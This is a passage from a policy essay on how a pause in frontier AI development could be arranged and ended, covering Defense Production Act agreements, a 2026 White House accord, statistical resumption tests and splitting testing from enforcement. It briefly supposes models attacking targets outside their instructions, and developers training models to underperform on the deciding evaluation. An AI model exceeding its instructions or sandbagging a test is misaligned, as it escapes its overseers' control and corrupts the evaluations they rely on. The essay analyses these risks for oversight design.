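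Without a new law, the best protection is a voluntary agreement under section 708 of the Defense Production Act. The procedure is roughly as follows:

1. The president, or an official acting for him, finds conditions that may directly threaten national defence, and consults companies about an agreement.
2. The companies draft it under government supervision.
3. The official certifies that the agreement is necessary. The attorney general must also find that nothing less harmful to competition would reasonably achieve its purpose.
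4. The agreement lasts for up to five years, and the government can extend it.
5. To use the antitrust defence, a company must show that it kept to the agreement.

In 2020 the Federal Emergency Management Agency used this section to set up an agreement that let companies coordinate supplies of medical equipment during the pandemic. That agreement was meant to get more goods to hospitals. An agreement to stop work would be unusual, and the government would have to explain how it helps national defence.

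The protection also depends on the administration's continued support, because the government can end an agreement, and companies that carry on afterwards lose their defence. A president who disliked a finding could therefore end the agreement just before the finding triggered a pause. Section 708 does not protect companies from European or British competition law either.

### The White House accord

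On September 29, 2026, President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press reported that the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. Trump called it "morally binding", but it is voluntary and legally unenforceable.

The accord contains no trigger, so no finding by CAISI or anyone else obliges a signatory to stop. An auditor may tell a board that its company's controls are poor, but the board does not have to act.

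The accord still has some value as a starting point, because most leading American developers have accepted outside auditors in the same document. If they wanted a trigger, they could add a pause clause and have the auditors verify it. They would then need antitrust protection, because a pause clause would restrict their output, which the current accord does not do.

### How a pause would end

The draft Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill has one of the clearer rules for ending a stop. An emergency direction lapses within six months unless the home secretary reviews it, finds that the danger remains and gives Parliament the reasons for renewing it. This sensibly limits the minister's power, but the rule doesn't specify what a developer must fix.

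An agreement could set a test for resuming. If the pause began because models attacked targets outside their instructions, for example, developers might have to show that this happens in fewer than 1% of runs. To show this with 95% confidence, a model would have to complete about 300 runs without a violation, because a model with a true rate of 1% would pass by luck about 5% of the time (0.99²⁹⁹ ≈ 0.05). At $168 a run, the median cost of GPT-6.2 Astra's successful runs on Zero Energy, the test would cost roughly $50,000.

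A developer could abuse the rule by making trivial changes and trying again. A model that still had a 1% rate would have about a 5% chance of passing each attempt, and about a 40% chance of passing at least once in ten attempts (1 − 0.95¹⁰). The agreement should therefore limit the number of attempts or require more runs each time. It should also let researchers keep using the paused models for safety work, since the models would be hard to repair without running them.

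If each developer can end its pause as soon as its own model passes the test, the fastest gains a lead, which rewards good safety work but also tempts companies to rush. If everyone must wait for the slowest, a company that has fallen behind can hold up the rest by failing on purpose. Setting one restart date for all developers, while keeping any that still fail the test paused, largely avoids both problems.

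Developers will probably keep buying chips during a pause. If their computing power doubles every year (a hypothetical rate), it will grow by about 41% in six months. The first training runs after the pause could then be much larger than the ones it interrupted, and capabilities might jump. A temporary limit on the size of those runs would prevent such a jump.

### Whether testers should be able to stop the companies they test

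If a bad result could halt their work, developers might withhold the next model, send it late or answer fewer questions. Congress seems to share this worry, because the AI Security and Innovation Act wins developers' cooperation partly by promising that governments won't regulate them using what they hand over.

More power could also distort the institutes' science. Testers who expect to defend a result in court may prefer an old, simple test to a new one that reveals more. Developers would have a strong reason to train their models to do badly on the deciding test. Researchers who joined an institute to do science might leave if it became an enforcement agency.

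The usual reply is to give testing and the power to order a pause to separate bodies, as American aviation does with investigation and regulation. The National Transportation Safety Board investigates accidents, but only the Federal Aviation Administration can ground an airline. Litigants can't use the board's accident reports in damages suits. This lets investigators concentrate on what happened and leaves the regulator to weigh their advice against the costs.

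Separating testing from the power to order a stop should protect the testers' judgment, but I expect it to do much less for developers' cooperation. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 10% chance that a test will lead to a stop that costs it $3 billion. The expected cost of allowing the test is $300 million, whoever signs the order. A trigger is meant to link the order closely to the test's finding, and the closer that link is, the less the separation reassures developers.

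Developers might cooperate more readily with a trigger for an industry-wide pause than with a power to block a single company's release. If $2 billion of that loss would come from rivals moving ahead during the stop, a pause that also binds the rivals cuts the expected cost to $100 million. The institutes would still need compulsory access to a developer that preferred to hide a result.

The institutes could also separate most of their research from the trigger. A small team would run a few fixed tests with legal consequences, while everyone else explored new dangers without such consequences. The draft Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill offers one way to protect the fixed tests, by letting inspectors forbid a developer from watching or recording an evaluation. That makes it harder to train a model for the test, but a developer required to pause would also find it harder to check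 whether the test was right.
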